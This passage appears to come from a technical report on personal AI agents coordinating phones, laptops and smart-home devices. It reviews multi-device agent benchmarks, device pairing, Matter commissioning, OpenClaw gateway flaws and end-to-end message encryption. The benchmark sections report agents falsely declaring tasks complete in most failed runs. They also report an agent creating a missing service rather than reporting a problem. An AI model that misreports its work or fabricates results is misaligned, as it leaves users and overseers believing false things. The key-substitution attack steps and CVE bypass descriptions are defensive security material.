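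The five test machines were a Windows desktop, three Linux workstations and a Linux server with graphics processors. The tests included no phone or smart home devices, although UFO3 has an agent for Android. Most of the tasks were computer administration, such as collecting logs and restarting services, and the testers had put the necessary files and scripts in place beforehand. Linux commands return text, which suits a language model, whereas on a phone an agent often has to navigate an app's screens. The 70.9% is therefore weak evidence of how well UFO3 would work in a household.

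However, one of its mistakes could easily happen at home. An agent asked to start a service on every Linux machine created the service on machines that didn't have it, instead of reporting a problem. In the errand, an agent told to move the day's first meeting might invent a meeting if the calendar is empty.

### A harder test with phones and a smart home

*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test much closer to the household example. Its full suite has 6,140 tasks on Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home with eleven types of appliance, including heaters. One task requires an agent to read a verification code on one phone and a contact on another, then submit both in a desktop browser. Software sets up the devices before the agent acts, then checks the resulting files, app records and appliance settings. A task counts as a success only if every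 required result is correct.

Li and colleagues ran five systems on a fixed subset of the tasks, with at most 50 steps per task. Four were language models that chose each action directly, and the fifth was UFO3, with GPT-5.5 as its model.

| System | Tasks completed | Average partial score (0 to 1) | Tasks that ran out of steps or time | Failed runs that ended in a false claim of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
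| UFO3 with GPT-5.5 | 12.5% | 0.212 | 38.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 0.262 | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0% | 0.252 | 33.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 0.213 | 35.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 0.201 | 56.0% | 38.1% |

Li and colleagues don't give the size of the subset, but all these percentages are consistent with 200 tasks. If the subset did have 200 tasks, UFO3 completed 25 and GPT-5.5 completed 24, and a one-task lead is very little evidence that UFO3 is better.

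No system completed any task that involved a phone, a desktop and the smart home together. The errand is such a task because it uses the phone's location, the laptop's calendar and the thermostat. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best current systems would probably score higher, but these results can't show by how much.

Across the five systems, 58.3% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete, and the other 41.7% ran out of steps or time. A false claim of completion is probably worse for the user than running out of steps or time, because it leaves her believing that the task is done.

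### Why UFO3 scored 12.5%

UFO3's score dropped from 70.9% even though it used a newer model in *DevicesWorld* (GPT-5.5) than in its own test (GPT-5). The tasks were different, and *DevicesWorld* checked every required result automatically instead of relying on volunteers' judgement. Li and colleagues also needed an adapter to translate UFO3's output into their format, which may have caused some of the failures.

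Phone apps caused many of the problems. In 51.9% of the runs where UFO3 ran out of steps or time, the main problem was that it never got information it needed from the source device. In these runs, UFO3 typically switched repeatedly between calendar views or searched the wrong page.

UFO3 also left out parts of the request more often than the other systems. A missing subgoal was the main cause in 20.4% of its false claims of completion. In some cases, the planning agent may never have created a subtask for the missing result. In others, a device agent reported that the result didn't exist but still ended with the signal for "finished", so the orchestrator counted the subtask as done. The lock and the loop check can't catch either mistake, because a valid graph can still be missing a step.

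Details can also get lost between the planning agent and the device. The planning agent summarises one result, writes the summary into the next subtask, and leaves a device agent to interpret it. If "lands at 11:40" becomes "lands late morning", the laptop agent can't choose the right time for the meeting. Agents should therefore pass exact values in separate fields that no model rewrites.

UFO3's planning brought little benefit over GPT-5.5 alone, and UFO3's average partial score was lower. Li and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems also had different prompts, interfaces and available history.

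### Which failures come from coordination

The low scores can reflect trouble using a single device as well as trouble coordinating several. In one task, an agent read a policy and a spreadsheet on a Linux computer but couldn't find the right time in a phone's calendar, so it never updated the spreadsheet and failed the whole task. An agent using only the phone might have got stuck at the same point.

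Among runs that ran out of steps or time, 44.6% failed mainly because the agent couldn't get the information it needed. Another 34.9% couldn't complete an action on the target device, such as saving a note or submitting a form. The remaining 20.5% didn't recover from an explicit error. Some of those errors, such as repeated Android timeouts, may have come from the test software.

In the clearest coordination failures, the agent worked on every relevant device and claimed success, but the results on at least two devices were wrong. These runs made up 25.7% of the false claims of success, or about 15% of all failed runs. To separate the two causes properly, testers could run each subtask alone on its device, supply the information it needs in advance, and compare the results with those from the full task.

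The agents might do better on the errand than these scores suggest, because they change the calendar and thermostat through tools. An agent that passes a date and time to a tool doesn't have to navigate calendar views, but it can still enter the wrong time and report that the job is done.

### Checking the final state

The most common fault behind false claims of completion, at 45.1%, was a result that existed but was wrong, such as a scheduled task with a missing setting. Agents often checked only that a file existed or that a command had returned without an error. Li and colleagues recommend that an agent keep a checklist of everything the user asked for and go through it on every device before it finishes. Their five types of false completion translate into checks for the errand:

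| Failure | In the errand | Check before finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subgoal | Nobody tells her partner | Compare the results with the original request as well as the plan |
| Wrong device or place | The new time goes into her private calendar | Confirm that the work calendar has changed |
| Wrong content | The meeting moves to 11:00, before she lands | Compare the new time with her arrival time |
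| Unsaved result | The agent edits the event but never saves it | Reopen the calendar and read the event again |
| Several results unfinished | The calendar still has the old time and the heating is on | Read the calendar and thermostat again, and check that both used the same delay notice |

The orchestrator should write this checklist before the work starts, so that a subtask missing from the plan isn't automatically missing from the checks too. Ordinary software can do most of the checking, since comparing two times doesn't require a language model. But it can't confirm that the partner has read the note, because an acknowledgment from his agent doesn't prove he has. The heating also needs a second check after she lands, because the correct setting changes then.

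Checking conditions before a subtask starts would help too. *JarvisGUI* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that operate several devices through their screens, has a file for each task that lists the conditions needed at the start and the criteria for success. An orchestrator could do the same for each subtask. "Move the meeting" would then require an existing meeting, which would prevent an agent from creating one just to move it.

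### Trying another method or another device

When a subtask fails, the orchestrator has to work out whether the whole device is unusable or only one way of using it. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Device Execution Through Stateful Control*, give the example of a command line that isn't allowed to write files. The same computer may still be able to save the file through an app's window. But if it has lost its network connection, any work that needs the network has to move to another device.

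Their system, OctoNest, makes these decisions at two levels. The agent on each device can use a programming interface (API), a command line or the screen, depending on what the device offers. After each attempt, it reads the result and tries something else, reports that the subtask is done, or passes the problem to the orchestrator with an account of what happened. The orchestrator then revises the remaining plan and may give the subtask to another device.

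To test OctoNest, Yao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *DevicesWorld*, made 158 variants of 23 tasks for two Linux and two Android devices. Some variants had no faults. In others, they disabled one method, made a device unable to do its part, or did both. They compared OctoNest with UFO3, which they had extended to use the same three methods. A run passed only if the system carried out every required step correctly on a permitted device.

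| Condition | OctoNest | Extended UFO3 |
|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 52.2% | 30.4% |
| One method fails | 54.8% | 38.1% |
| One device can't do its part | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| Both kinds of fault | 31.6% | 10.5% |
| All variants | 41.1% | 22.8% |

The overall gain was about 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 7 to 29). OctoNest used slightly more tokens per attempt but about 40% fewer per passing run. The 41.1% isn't comparable with the 12.5% in *DevicesWorld*, because the tasks, models and scoring differed and there was no smart home.

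Yao and colleagues also removed parts of OctoNest and ran it again on 82 of the variants. The full system passed 43.9% of them. The rate fell to 22.0% when the orchestrator couldn't change its plan, to 14.6% when each device agent had to choose its method once and keep to it, and to 30.5% when device agents reported failures without giving a reason. In that last case, the orchestrator retried on the same device about half the time and moved the work to another device the other half, because it had difficulty telling which was needed. An error report should therefore include the cause, such as "calendar login expired" or "laptop offline".

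In the errand, the laptop agent could use the calendar app's window if the calendar tool stopped working. If the laptop were asleep, a cloud agent with its own calendar login could move the meeting. But nothing can replace the hub, because it is the only one in the home connected to the thermostat. In the tests where a device couldn't do its part, Yao and colleagues always left another of the same type available. Here, if the hub fails, the only options are to keep trying it and to ask her partner to set the heating by hand.

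## Pairing devices and giving each agent an identity

If the laptop is asleep, the order to move the meeting goes instead to the cloud agent, which runs on a different machine. The sender must verify that this machine runs the user's agent, and the machine must verify that the order comes from one of her devices. Both checks are easy once each side has the other's genuine public key. Pairing, the first exchange of keys, is harder because two devices with no shared history have nothing to compare a key with.

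### How an attacker replaces a key

Suppose the user buys a new hub and pairs it with her phone over the home Wi-Fi. Each device sends the other its public key. An attacker who has taken over the router can interfere like this:

1. The phone sends its public key. The attacker keeps it and sends the hub one of his own keys.
2. The hub sends its public key. The attacker keeps that too and sends the phone another of his own keys.
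3. The phone encrypts a heating order with the key it has stored for the hub. The attacker decrypts the order, reads or changes it, encrypts it again with the hub's real key and passes it on.
4. The hub's replies travel back the same way.

Both devices report a secure connection and the heating works, so the user may not notice the attack. Signing the hub's messages doesn't help, because the phone would check the signatures with the attacker's key. On the web, certificates prevent this because an authority confirms who controls a web address, but a new hub has no web address to confirm.

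A partial remedy is to store the first key that arrives and reject any different key later. This protects later connections if no attacker was present at the first one and nothing overwrites the stored key. OpenClaw's phone apps did allow a stored value to be overwritten. The OpenClaw gateway announces itself on the local network with a short record that anyone on the network can forge. The record includes a fingerprint, a short value computed from the gateway's certificate. According to GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories, the iPhone and Android apps once let this fingerprint replace the one they had stored. The iPhone app also took the gateway's address from the record. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi could probably have directed that app to his own machine and supplied a fingerprint that made the machine look genuine.

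### Checking the key another way

A check is reliable only if some information passes between the devices by a route the attacker can't alter, such as a camera, a sticker or the user's eyes.

A QR code on the hub's screen can contain the hub's public key or its fingerprint. The phone scans the code and rejects any other key that arrives over Wi-Fi. An attacker who photographs the code gains nothing, since the key is public. However, the scan only identifies the hub to the phone. The code can also contain a secret that the phone sends back to identify itself to the hub, but then an attacker who photographs the code could use the secret until it expires. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes a setup link that contains a single-use token that expires after ten minutes, the gateway's address and, where the gateway serves its own certificate, the certificate's fingerprint.

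If both devices have screens, each can compute a short number from the two public keys it has seen, and the user compares the numbers. If an attacker has replaced the keys, the two devices have seen different pairs, so the numbers should differ. Six digits allow a million numbers, but an attacker who sees both real keys before sending his own can prepare a thousand candidate keys for each side. That gives him a million combinations and about a 63% chance that at least one produces matching numbers. A sound protocol therefore makes each device commit to a random value, by sending a hash of it, before it sees the other device's value. The number depends on both values, so the attacker gets one blind try with a one-in-a-million chance. Users may still confirm a match without comparing the numbers. OpenClaw has an experimental way of inviting remote devices that requires the owner to compare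 a six-digit code.

A thermostat may have no camera or useful screen, only a passcode on a sticker. The phone can't send the passcode openly, and sending a hash of it is hardly better. If the passcode has eight digits, an attacker who records the hash can try all 100 million possibilities on their own computer. A password-authenticated key exchange prevents this by mixing the passcode into the key agreement.

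### The exchange inside Matter's setup code

Matter uses an exchange called SPAKE2+, as *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) explains. SPAKE2+ builds on Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which the phone picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the thermostat picks y and sends gʸ. The base g is public, but working back from gˣ to x is impractical. Each side raises what it received to its own secret number, so both get gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't compute. But Diffie–Hellman alone doesn't stop an attacker in the middle from carrying out a separate exchange with each side.

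SPAKE2+ prevents that by hiding the values behind the passcode. The passcode determines two further numbers, w and v. In simplified form:

1. The phone sends gˣ·Mʷ, where M is a public constant.
2. The thermostat sends gʸ·Nʷ, where N is another public constant.
3. Each side divides out the part that depends on w and computes gˣʸ as before.
4. Each side also computes gʸᵛ. The phone does this from gʸ and v, and the thermostat from y and a stored copy of gᵛ.
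5. Both derive a session key from these results and exchange check values to confirm that they have the same one.

An attacker in the middle who guesses the passcode wrongly ends up with different keys, so the check fails. The attacker learns only that this guess was wrong and needs a new live attempt to test another. Recording the messages doesn't help test guesses, because a recorded value of gˣ·Mʷ is consistent with every possible w.

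The thermostat stores w and gᵛ but not v or the passcode. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Device Attestation*, the manufacturer computes this stored data, called the verifier, from the passcode, a random value (the salt) and an iteration count, which sets how much computing each guess takes. Someone who copies the verifier can still search for the passcode offline, but higher iteration counts slow the search. Anyone who can read the sticker can get the passcode without searching.

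### Commissioning a Matter thermostat

A fabric is a group of Matter devices that accept certificates from the same authority. Commissioning is the procedure that adds a device to a fabric. If the user adds a thermostat with her phone, it goes roughly like this:

1. The phone gets the passcode from a QR code, a typed code or an NFC tag, a chip that the phone reads by touch, as Nordic Semiconductor describes. The phone and the thermostat use it to set up a temporary encrypted session, often over Bluetooth.
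2. The phone asks the thermostat for attestation, which is proof that it is a certified product. The phone sends a fresh 32-byte random value, and the thermostat signs a reply with a private key that its manufacturer installed.
3. The phone checks the signature and the certificates behind it.
4. The thermostat creates a new key pair for use in this home. The phone has the fabric's authority sign the public key, which produces the thermostat's operational certificate.
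5. The phone writes an access control list to the thermostat, which states who may administer it.
6. The phone supplies the Wi-Fi password or the equivalent for another type of network. Silicon Labs puts this after the certificate, while Nordic Semiconductor puts it before.
7. The thermostat joins the network and opens a new session in which both sides prove their identity with operational certificates. It takes three messages, according to *Things that Matter* (2026), and the passcode plays no further part.

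Google's *Attestation* describes what the phone checks in step 3. The thermostat's own certificate must trace back through an intermediate certificate to a root authority on a shared list, the Distributed Compliance Ledger. The random value in the reply must match the one the phone sent. The product must also have a valid declaration that it passed the compliance tests, issued by the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which runs Matter.

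The signed reply also includes a value derived from the current session. A fake thermostat can't sign the reply itself, but it could forward the phone's random value to a genuine thermostat elsewhere. The genuine one would then sign a value from its session with the fake. That value wouldn't match the phone's session, so the phone would reject the reply.

Attestation shows where a thermostat came from but little about its present condition. A device can report digests of its firmware (its built-in software) for comparison with the ledger, but this is optional, so a genuine thermostat with outdated, vulnerable firmware could pass every required check.

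Matter doesn't require the phone to attest itself. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* points out that any program can therefore act as a Matter controller, and exploits this. An attacker who has the setup code and reaches an uncommissioned thermostat first doesn't need a certified phone to commission it.

After commissioning, the thermostat can identify the hub and check it against the access list, but it can't identify which agent on the hub requested the heating. If her agent and her partner's both send requests through the hub, the thermostat receives commands authenticated with the same certificate.

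### Four identities and what each one proves

A personal agent's message can involve the user, the device, the agent software and the session. Each can have its own key.

| Identity | Where the key is | What a valid signature proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | On her phone, usable only after she unlocks it | Someone who could unlock the key approved this exact text | Whether she read it or understood it |
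| Device | In the laptop's secure chip or in a file | A program with access to the laptop's key sent the message | Which program, and for whom |
| Agent software | With the software's publisher | The program is the one the publisher released | What the model has read since it started |
| Session | In memory, for one connection or one run | The message belongs to that connection or run | Whether anyone should have started it |

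Most protocols use a shared secret key rather than a signature for the messages within a session, but the proof has the same limits.

The hub needs more than one of these to authenticate the delay notice. The cloud agent runs on a company's server that may also run agents for thousands of other customers. If the hub checked only the server's certificate, any of those agents could send it a delay notice, so it also needs a key or token tied to her agent. Likewise, the hub can trust an A2A Agent Card only as far as it can trust the card's signature.

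A publisher's signature is weaker evidence for agent software than for an ordinary program, because an agent that has read a hostile email runs the same code as one that hasn't. Giving each installed agent its own key would help the hub tell two agents on one laptop apart, if other programs on the laptop can't read the keys.

A signature also covers only the fields the sender included in it. Vulners' *OpenClaw* describes a flaw in which a paired device could reconnect and claim to be a different type. OpenClaw used the type to decide which commands the device could offer, but the device's signature didn't cover that field. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* now recommends a signature format that includes the device type. OpenClaw still accepts the older format, and uses the device details it stored at pairing to limit the commands.

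### Keys in hardware and tokens in files

A secure chip can create a private key and sign with it without releasing it. Malware on a laptop with such a chip can have the chip sign messages while the malware is running, but it can't copy the key and use it from another computer after the owner switches the laptop off. Silicon Labs' *Matter Device Attestation* recommends storing a Matter device's attestation key in the most secure location possible.

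Many phones can also require a fingerprint before each use of a key. This suits approvals but not a task that has to run while the user is on a plane. She could pair devices and grant permissions with a key that requires her fingerprint, and give each device a second key that works unattended for routine messages.

A token gives less protection, because anyone who copies it can usually use it. If all five agents in the household use the same token, the gateway can't distinguish between them, so it has to give every holder the permissions of the agent that needs the most. If the token leaks from an old tablet, the owner has to replace it on all five agents.

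OpenClaw still supports a shared secret for connecting to the gateway, but after pairing, the gateway issues a separate token for each device and role. The laptop would have the node role, while an operator controls the gateway. With few exceptions, the device must also sign a fresh random value from the gateway every time it connects, so a copied device token shouldn't normally be enough to connect.

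### How OpenClaw means to pair a laptop

In OpenClaw, permission to connect and permission to carry out commands are separate approvals. With manual approval, pairing the laptop works like this:

1. The laptop creates a key pair and derives its device ID from the public key, so another machine can't use the same ID without the private key.
2. The laptop connects, and the gateway sends it a random value. The laptop signs that value together with its device ID, the role it wants and the permissions it requests.
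3. The gateway records a pairing request, which expires after five minutes. The owner approves it, and the gateway issues a device token.
4. The laptop lists the commands it can carry out. The gateway stores this list as a second request and blocks every command on it until the owner approves.
5. If the laptop later offers more commands, the owner has to approve those too.

The owner needs administrator rights to approve some commands, such as those that run shell commands or control the browser. The gateway's own rules and the laptop's settings can still block an approved command.

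Several shortcuts skip the questions. A setup link from an administrator approves both the laptop and its first list of commands, even if the list includes shell commands. The laptop has its own setting for approving shell commands, but by default it allows all of them without asking. OpenClaw advises owners who find that access too broad to change the setting before they use a link. An owner who pastes the link so the agent can read her calendar may therefore also let it run any shell command.

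Another shortcut, on by default, uses SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer. If the gateway can already log in to the laptop, it gets the device ID and public key from the OpenClaw program there and approves the request only if both match exactly. The SSH login serves as the second route that a network attacker can't alter. It is good evidence that the laptop belongs to the owner, but the same step also approves the first list of commands, and the login doesn't show that the owner wants an agent to run commands on the laptop.

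The gateway also automatically approves connections from its own machine. This is risky because a proxy on that machine can forward requests from the internet, which then appear to be local. GitLab lists this mistake of trusting local requests in OpenClaw's BlueBubbles plugin for iMessage, which accepted any request from the local address without a password. According to the OpenClaw pairing documentation, if a pairing request has headers showing that a proxy forwarded it, the gateway does not treat it as local and requires approval.

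### Three missing checks

Three flaws from early 2026 each let a device bypass one of these steps. The primary records are *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), *CVE-2026-32001* (2026) and *CVE-2026-41352* (2026), which the security company VulnCheck wrote for CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. VulnCheck also scored each flaw from 0 to 10 with two versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

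| Flaw | Missing check | Fixed in version | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28472 | Is the token valid? | 2026.2.2 | 9.2 (critical) | 8.1 (high) |
| CVE-2026-32001 | Does this node have a device identity? | 2026.2.22 | 5.3 (medium) | 5.4 (medium) |
| CVE-2026-41352 | Has the owner approved this node's commands? | 2026.3.31 | 7.7 (high) | 8.8 (high) |

CVE-2026-28472 was an error in the rule for skipping the device identity check. A client with the right shared token was allowed to connect without a device identity. But the gateway applied this exception before it had checked the token:

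```
Before: if the token field is not empty,        skip the device identity check
After:  if the token or password is correct,    skip the device identity check
```

The token still had to be correct unless the client could log in another way. OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory, describes how a client could do so through Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. Some owners reach their gateway over this network, and the gateway can use Tailscale to identify who is connecting. A client on the network could skip the device identity check by putting any text in the token field. The gateway then accepted the client's Tailscale login without checking the token. Depending on the version and settings, the client could end up with operator access. Since the fix, a client that logs in through Tailscale without a correct token or password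 has needed a device identity.

The GitHub advisory scores this flaw higher than VulnCheck does, at 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under CVSS 3.1. Much of the difference arises because VulnCheck rated the attack as complex and GitHub didn't. VulnCheck presumably did so because the attack needs a particular setup. NVD's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats VulnCheck's CVSS 4.0 score without an assessment of its own. A household that doesn't use Tailscale may have faced much less risk than these scores indicate.

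CVE-2026-32001 allowed a client with the shared token to connect to the gateway without a device identity and claim to be a node (OSV, *GHSA-rv2q-f2h5-6xmg*, 2026). Nodes may report events, some of which start the agent or give it a transcript of speech. In the household, a guest who had once copied the token could have connected his own computer as the kitchen hub and sent the agent a sentence that nobody had spoken. The fix requires a device identity from every node, even one with the correct token.

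In CVE-2026-41352, the gateway didn't enforce the approval that a device's commands need in addition to pairing, which only lets the device connect. OpenClaw's maintainers confirm in OSV's *GHSA-xj9w-5r6q-x6v4* (2026) that a paired device with a genuine identity could make its commands available without that approval. VulnCheck says an attacker could then run arbitrary node commands on the host system. The maintainers considered a "high" severity rating sufficient because an attacker first needed a paired device. Since version 2026.3.31, the gateway has blocked a node's commands until the owner approves them and discarded any that were waiting.

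Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a similar flaw that soon appeared, CVE-2026-42432. It let a paired node reconnect with a longer list of commands, including ones that run programs, without a new approval. Version 2026.4.8 fixed it. These flaws arose because the gateway skipped a check or accepted proof of one thing as proof of another, not because the cryptography failed.

None of the records shows that anyone used these flaws in an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note to each of the three VulnCheck records listing exploitation as "none". But CISA wrote the notes one to four days after VulnCheck published the records, so the notes don't rule out later attacks on gateways that nobody updated.

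### A second phone and a guest

When the user buys a second phone, it should create its own keys, and she should approve it from a device she already trusts. Copying the old phone's keys would be quicker, but then the gateway couldn't tell the phones apart or block only the one she loses.

If she pairs the new phone with OpenClaw's built-in setup code, the phone gets a node token and a limited operator token, which doesn't let it approve other devices or act as administrator. This is a sensible default, but the new phone can't fully replace the old one. She can still approve devices from the command line on the gateway, and she should test this before she needs it. Removing the old phone is a separate problem, and one flaw in that process, CVE-2026-53843, could restore a node's access after the owner had withdrawn it.

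Her partner may prefer another smart-home platform. Matter's Multi-Admin feature can give a second platform access to a device. Each platform normally has its own fabric, which Nordic Semiconductor describes as a separate security domain whose devices can't control those in another fabric without explicit authorization. Matter 1.6, released in June 2026, adds Joint Fabric, which lets several platforms manage the same devices together, according to matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6*. That should make sharing easier, but she and her partner would still need to agree on who can add and remove devices.

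A guest may need only the lights and heating for a weekend. The guest should get a separate identity with only those permissions and an end date, and shouldn't get the setup codes, the shared token or administrator rights. A guest with administrator rights could probably add their own controller, which might keep working after they leave. OpenClaw is a poor fit for guests because, under its security guidance, only trusted users should be able to reach the gateway. It would be safer for the guest to ask the hub's agent for more heat, and for the hub to treat the request as coming from someone who may change the temperature but not read the calendar.

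## Encrypting and authenticating each message

After pairing, the phone and the hub have each other's genuine public keys. Most agent software uses keys only to protect the connection to the next machine, so every relay along the way can read the messages. The phone and the hub can prevent this by encrypting each message so that only the receiving device can read it.

### What TLS protects and where it ends

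TLS encrypts a connection and numbers each piece of data sent over it, so the operator of a fake airport Wi-Fi network normally can't reorder or repeat anything within that connection. But the gateway usually identifies the phone only by an access token, which a thief can reuse. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) therefore recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates, so the receiver can verify who has connected before it processes any content.

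Suppose the phone sends the hub "turn the heating on" through a cloud gateway, with mutual TLS on both connections:

1. The phone encrypts the text with the keys it shares with the gateway.
2. The gateway decrypts it, reads that it is for the hub, and finds the hub's connection.
3. The gateway encrypts the text again with the keys it shares with the hub.
4. The hub decrypts it and confirms that it came from the gateway.

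Between steps 2 and 3, the gateway has the plain text. It can copy the order, change "on" to "off", or keep it and send it next week. Mutual TLS doesn't prevent any of this, because the hub checks the gateway's certificate, not the phone's. The numbering inside TLS doesn't stop a repeated order either, because the gateway sends it as new data with a new number.

Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secure*, identifies the same weakness in orchestrators and message brokers generally, and wants future protocols to let brokers route messages without access to their contents. The document is a draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, that expired in July 2026 and has no official standing, but the weakness it describes follows directly from how TLS works.

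### Building a protected message

A message that is safe to hand to the gateway needs several fields. This is the order the phone might send at 12:20 on a Friday, when the user is an hour from home:

```
Deliver to:  hub agent              <- the gateway reads only this

Encrypted for the hub:
  Sender:     phone agent
  Recipient:  hub agent
  Task:       Friday flight errand
  Number:     17
  Expires:    12:25
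  Content:    turn the heating on
  Signature:  covers the six fields above
```

Encryption hides the order but doesn't show who wrote it, because anyone can encrypt a message with the hub's public key. The signature shows who wrote it, but the hub must check it with the key it stored for the phone at pairing, never with a key that arrives in the message. The other fields are useful only because the signature covers them.

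| What an attacker tries | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | The gateway writes its own heating order | Signature |
| Redirection | Malware on the laptop passes a signed "cancel that" from the phone on to the hub | Recipient |
| Reuse in another task | An approval for one errand turns up in a different one | Task |
| Reordering | "Heating off" (15) arrives after "heating on" (17) | Number |
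| Replay | The gateway sends Friday's order again on Monday | Number, and usually expiry |
| Delay | The gateway holds Friday's order back until Monday | Expiry |

A recipient can redirect a message even when the encryption is sound. The laptop can decrypt the "cancel that" message the phone sent it and encrypt it again for the hub, and the phone's signature remains valid. The hub can reject the message only because the signed content names the laptop as the recipient.

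On Friday, the hub accepts message 17 from the phone and records 17 as the highest number so far. The gateway can't read the message, but it keeps a copy and replays it on Monday, when the house is empty. The copy decrypts correctly, and its signature and recipient are valid. The hub rejects it because its number isn't higher than the recorded 17, and because the order expired at 12:25 on Friday.

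The hub needs to check both the message number and the expiry time because either check can fail. If the owner restores the hub from Thursday's backup, the last message on record may be number 12, so the hub would accept number 17 again unless it had expired. If a power cut sets the hub's clock back, an expired message can look current, and the hub has to rely on the number to reject it. The number doesn't protect against delays, though, because a message that the gateway held back is still new to the hub when it arrives.

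A nonce, a random value used once, can replace a message's sequence number. The hub then has to remember each nonce until its message expires. Nonces suit an agent that runs as several copies in the cloud, because the copies don't have to share a counter. However, nonces don't show the order of messages.

If the phone gets no acknowledgment, it may need to resend the message. It should use the same number, so that the hub recognises the message and repeats the acknowledgment without acting again. The hub would treat a message with a new number as a second command. None of these fields can force the gateway to deliver anything, but the phone can detect a problem when an acknowledgment is missing.

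A signature covers exact bytes, so a relay can break it by accident. For example, a relay that reads JSON, the text format most web services use, may write the fields back in a different order, so the signature no longer matches even though the meaning is the same. Budzyn and colleagues propose CBOR, a compact binary format, inside an envelope standard called COSE. The sender could also sign a block of bytes, in any format, that relays pass on without opening.

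### Three ways to manage the keys

Two properties limit the damage when someone steals a key. Forward secrecy means the stolen key can't decrypt messages sent before the theft. With post-compromise security, the thief also loses the ability to read new messages once the devices have exchanged fresh keys. This assumes the attacker no longer has access to the devices, because malware still on a phone can steal the new keys too.

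**HPKE**, short for Hybrid Public Key Encryption, protects a single message. It uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The hub publishes its value gʳ in advance and keeps r secret. The phone picks a fresh secret number e, encrypts the message with a key derived from gᵉʳ, attaches gᵉ and deletes e. The hub can be offline, because the phone needs only gʳ. But a thief who later gets r can read every recorded message to that key. The hub can limit this by replacing its key pair often and deleting the old one. HPKE's basic mode doesn't identify the sender, so the message still needs its signature.

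**A ratchet** suits two devices that exchange many messages. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, uses one that changes keys in two ways. For each message, both devices run the current chain key through a one-way function H and then delete it:

```
message key i    = H(chain key i, "message")
chain key i + 1  = H(chain key i, "next")
```

A thief who copies the phone's keys after message 20 can't run H backwards to read messages 1 to 20, but can compute the keys for message 21 onwards. To cut him off, the sender includes a fresh public key each time the conversation changes direction, and both devices mix a new Diffie–Hellman result into the chain. The thief can still read the hub's next reply, because the hub computed that reply's key using the phone's old public key, and he has the matching private key. The phone then creates a new private key that he doesn't have, so he can't read its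 next message.

This recovery wouldn't happen if the hub never replied to commands, so its acknowledgments should carry fresh keys. A ratchet is also awkward to back up, because restoring the hub from last week's copy brings back keys that no longer match the phone's, and the two have to start a new session.

**Messaging Layer Security (MLS)**, an IETF standard from 2023, gives a group a shared key, so a sender encrypts each message once and every member can read it. Each sender also signs their messages, because the shared key alone would let any member pose as another. The group moves to a new shared key whenever someone joins, leaves or refreshes their keys. Members delete the old keys, which gives forward secrecy, and if a member's keys are stolen, refreshing them restores privacy for the whole group. All members must process these changes in the same order, so a server usually has to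 choose between two that arrive together, which it can do without reading the messages.

If the household used a group, every member could read every message, so the laptop would receive the heating order, which reveals when the house is empty. Pairwise keys are better for the separate orders, while a group makes sense for information that all its members need.

### Removing one of five devices

If the laptop is stolen, each of the other four agents deletes its pairwise keys for the laptop. The remaining six pairs keep their keys, because the laptop never had them.

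In a group, the laptop has the shared key, so the other four devices need a new one. The simplest way is for the phone to create it and send a separately encrypted copy to each of the other three. MLS reduces the number of copies by arranging the members as the leaves of a binary tree. Each branching point has a key pair, and only the devices below it hold the private key, so they can all decrypt the same copy.

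With five devices, this saves almost nothing. Removing the laptop takes two or three encrypted copies, depending on where it and the phone are in the tree. In a full tree of 1,024 members, removing one takes between 9 and 18 copies with MLS, instead of 1,022 separate ones. That is a good reason for a company with a thousand agents to use MLS, but a household would need other reasons, such as having a tested standard for changing members.

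With either method, removing the laptop has no effect on another device until that device receives the update. If the hub is offline, for example, it keeps accepting messages under the old keys until it reconnects.

### Sleeping devices, several recipients and small hardware

A laptop that is asleep when the delay notice arrives can't take part in a key exchange. HPKE doesn't require it to, so the gateway can store the encrypted message until the laptop wakes. A ratchet session can also continue while one side is offline, but starting a new one requires a public key from the offline device. In Signal, each device uploads a supply of single-use public keys in advance, and MLS does something similar. The device signs these keys, so the gateway can't substitute its own. MLS also requires a returning device to catch up on the key changes it missed.

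Message expiry times have to allow for devices being asleep. An order to turn on the heating should expire within minutes, but an order to move a meeting is useful until shortly before the meeting begins. A single limit for all messages would either reject the meeting order while it was still useful or allow the heating order to be accepted hours late.

The delay notice goes to both the laptop and the hub. The cloud agent can encrypt the text once with a random key, then use HPKE to encrypt that key separately for each recipient. The signed part should list both recipients. The note to her partner should be a separate message, because his agent needs only the arrival time.

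A thermostat may have little memory and a slow radio, so the phone's end-to-end encryption can end at the hub. The hub then sends the command over its Matter session, which uses fast symmetric encryption and a counter to block replayed messages. This lets the hub read the command, which is acceptable here because it needs to. An old device with no encryption of its own is less secure, since anyone on the home network may be able to command it directly.

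### Which agent transports encrypt end to end

TLS protects MCP's web connections one hop at a time, and the documented fields of UFO3's protocol don't include a signature. Zhang found in January 2026 that A2A defines structured messages but requires neither end-to-end encryption nor signatures on the task's context. AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building groups of agents, relies entirely on whatever carries its messages to protect them. Zhang lists brokers for MQTT, a messaging protocol common in home automation, among the intermediaries that handle messages in plain text. Developers can put an encrypted block inside any of these messages, but both agents must then support the same format for it, which the protocol doesn't define.

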